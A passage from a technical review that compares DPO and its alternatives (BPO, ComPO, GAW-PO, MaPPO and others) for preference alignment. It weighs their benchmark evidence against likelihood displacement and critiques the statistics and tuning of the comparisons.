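| DPO | 41.0% | 2 | 71.2% | 39.3% |
| IPO | 43.1% | 3 | 75.6% | 39.7% |
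| Cal-DPO | 43.6% | 6 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DPOP | 44.9% | 7 | 77.0% | 30.9% |
| BPO | 46.7% | 9 | 75.8% | 31.2% |

The averages suggest that keeping preferred responses likely improves scores, but they give each test equal weight. Seven AIME problems account for 4.7 of BPO's 5.7-point lead over DPO, and five account for 3.3 of DPOP's 3.9-point lead. The MATH500 results are stronger evidence, since all four alternatives beat DPO by at least four points. On Minerva Math, however, DPO beat BPO, DPOP and Cal-DPO by 8 to 15 points.

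A version of the same base model that earlier work had trained with ordinary SFT averaged 44.4%, higher than DPO, IPO and Cal-DPO. BPO's best score depended on a second change, which replaced DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss. With the logistic loss, BPO averaged 44.5%.

### ComPO

All these losses apply the same formula to every pair. Filtering by CHES score discards the pairs most likely to cause displacement, but those pairs may still contain useful information. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ComPO, which keeps difficult pairs and learns from them without using the gradient of a loss. ComPO counts a pair as difficult if the reference model gives its two responses similar likelihoods, and trains on the rest with an ordinary method such as DPO.

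For a difficult pair, ComPO tests small random changes to the model's weights. A change counts as an improvement only if it both makes the preferred response more likely and makes the dispreferred one less likely. ComPO records each result as a single bit, combines the bits to estimate the best direction, and takes a step in that direction. Under DPO, a step that makes both responses less likely still counts as progress if the dispreferred response's likelihood falls further.

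A simple case shows what this achieves. Suppose ComPO tries a very large number of tiny changes, equally likely in every direction, on one pair. By symmetry, the changes that pass both tests point on average along

$$\frac{g^+}{\|g^+\|}-\frac{g^-}{\|g^-\|}.$$

A small step in this direction never lowers the preferred response's log-probability, because the change is proportional to $\|g^+\|$ times one minus the cosine. If the preferred and dispreferred gradients have norms of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the log-probabilities of the two responses change by +0.4 and −0.8, whereas DPO would change them by −0.2 and −2.8. So the model can learn the preference without displacement, even from a pair that causes it under DPO.

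In practice, ComPO changes only the model's output layer and ignores small entries in the estimated direction, which keeps the number of trials manageable. Changing only the output layer may itself prevent some displacement, because it leaves the hidden embeddings fixed. Razin and colleagues proved that DPO can't make a one-token preferred response less likely when those embeddings are fixed. Running DPO on the output layer alone for the difficult pairs would show how much the comparisons add.

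Similar likelihood is also a doubtful way to find the pairs that cause problems. Unrelated responses can be equally likely, and responses that the model represents similarly can differ greatly in length and therefore in likelihood.

Chen and colleagues report improvements over existing methods, including higher length-controlled win rates, on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma-2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. They describe the likelihood changes in individual pairs as consistent with less displacement.

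### Twenty losses on one task

Most of these results come from the people who proposed the methods. Li (2026) ran a more neutral test in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and 19 alternatives on preference pairs that the model had generated from GSM8K problems. Every loss had five runs and used the same data, optimiser and code. Some of the results appear below. The $p$-value is the probability of a difference from DPO at least this large if the two losses were equally good.

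| | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from DPO | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4% | +1.7 | 0.219 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, about one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance even if every loss were equally good. Li therefore divided the 0.05 threshold by 19, lowering it to 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly at that threshold, and it performed worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO and that changing the loss brings negligible gains.

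The experiment is too small to support the second claim. The standard deviation of DPO's accuracy across runs was 2.3 points. With five runs each, a loss about as variable as DPOP would have needed a lead of nearly six points to meet the threshold. Li says the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, but one point is less than the standard error of the difference between DPO and DPOP. The result is compatible with no improvement and also with an improvement of several points.

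A software bug makes the statistics harder to trust. The random seed was supposed to vary the order of the training data but had no effect, and for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with the same training loss. After fixing the bug, Li repeated the experiment for a few methods with three seeds each. IPO scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, while DPO scored between 48.2% and 49.6%.

That advantage did not carry over to the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the model, trained with LoRA. DPO scored 83.9% and IPO 81.4%, while SimPO, the worst of the 20 losses on the small model, scored highest at 85.8%. On MATH, the harder set of problems, the small model's scores with five methods were within 0.54 points of one another.

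ORPO, DPOP, Cal-DPO and CPO all act directly to keep the preferred response likely, and all four scored higher than DPO on the small model. This may have more to do with the task than with displacement. SFT on the dataset's own solutions scored 54.4% in the repeated runs, higher than any of the 20 losses, so the small model seems to have benefited from almost anything resembling SFT. Li did not measure the likelihood of preferred responses, so the experiment can't show whether preventing that likelihood from falling caused the gains.

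### Against well-tuned DPO

Li's experiment also used published default settings for every loss, including $\beta=0.1$ for DPO, so it does not show how much tuning would help. A new loss can look better than DPO simply because its default settings suit the task.

*GAW-PO* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by sweeping $\beta$ for both DPO and its own method, which weakens the downward push on those tokens of the dispreferred response whose gradients align with preferred behaviour. DPO's average score on 11 benchmarks peaked at a $\beta$ of about 0.02, well below the usual 0.1. It fell sharply at lower values, and DPO lost almost all its performance at the lowest setting. GAW-PO stayed stable throughout and at $\beta=0.002$ beat DPO's best result. The sweep covers only $\beta$, but it suggests that protecting content the two responses share lets a model move further from the reference without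 its performance collapsing.

AdaDPO was also compared with a tuned baseline, which it beat only slightly and on only some measures. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports gains from MaPPO, which weakens the downward push on the dispreferred response's likelihood. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding MaPPO to DPO and to four variants generally improved results on three chat benchmarks. MaPPO adds no hyperparameters, which simplifies the comparison but doesn't show that the DPO baseline was well tuned.

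The evidence that these methods make preferred responses more likely is stronger than the evidence that they improve answers. DPO-Shift and Gate-DPO both kept preferred responses much more likely than DPO did, but DPO-Shift rarely improved MT-Bench scores, and the tests of Gate-DPO's answers were very small. HyPO's reported gains are in answer quality and in how often the model ranks a pair correctly, neither of which requires the preferred response to become more likely. There is evidence of both effects from the same training setup for the likelihood term on GSM8K and for BPO on competition mathematics. In both cases the preferred response was a solution with a correct final answer, and neither experiment compared the new loss with a DPO baseline tuned as thoroughly as the one in *GAW-PO*.
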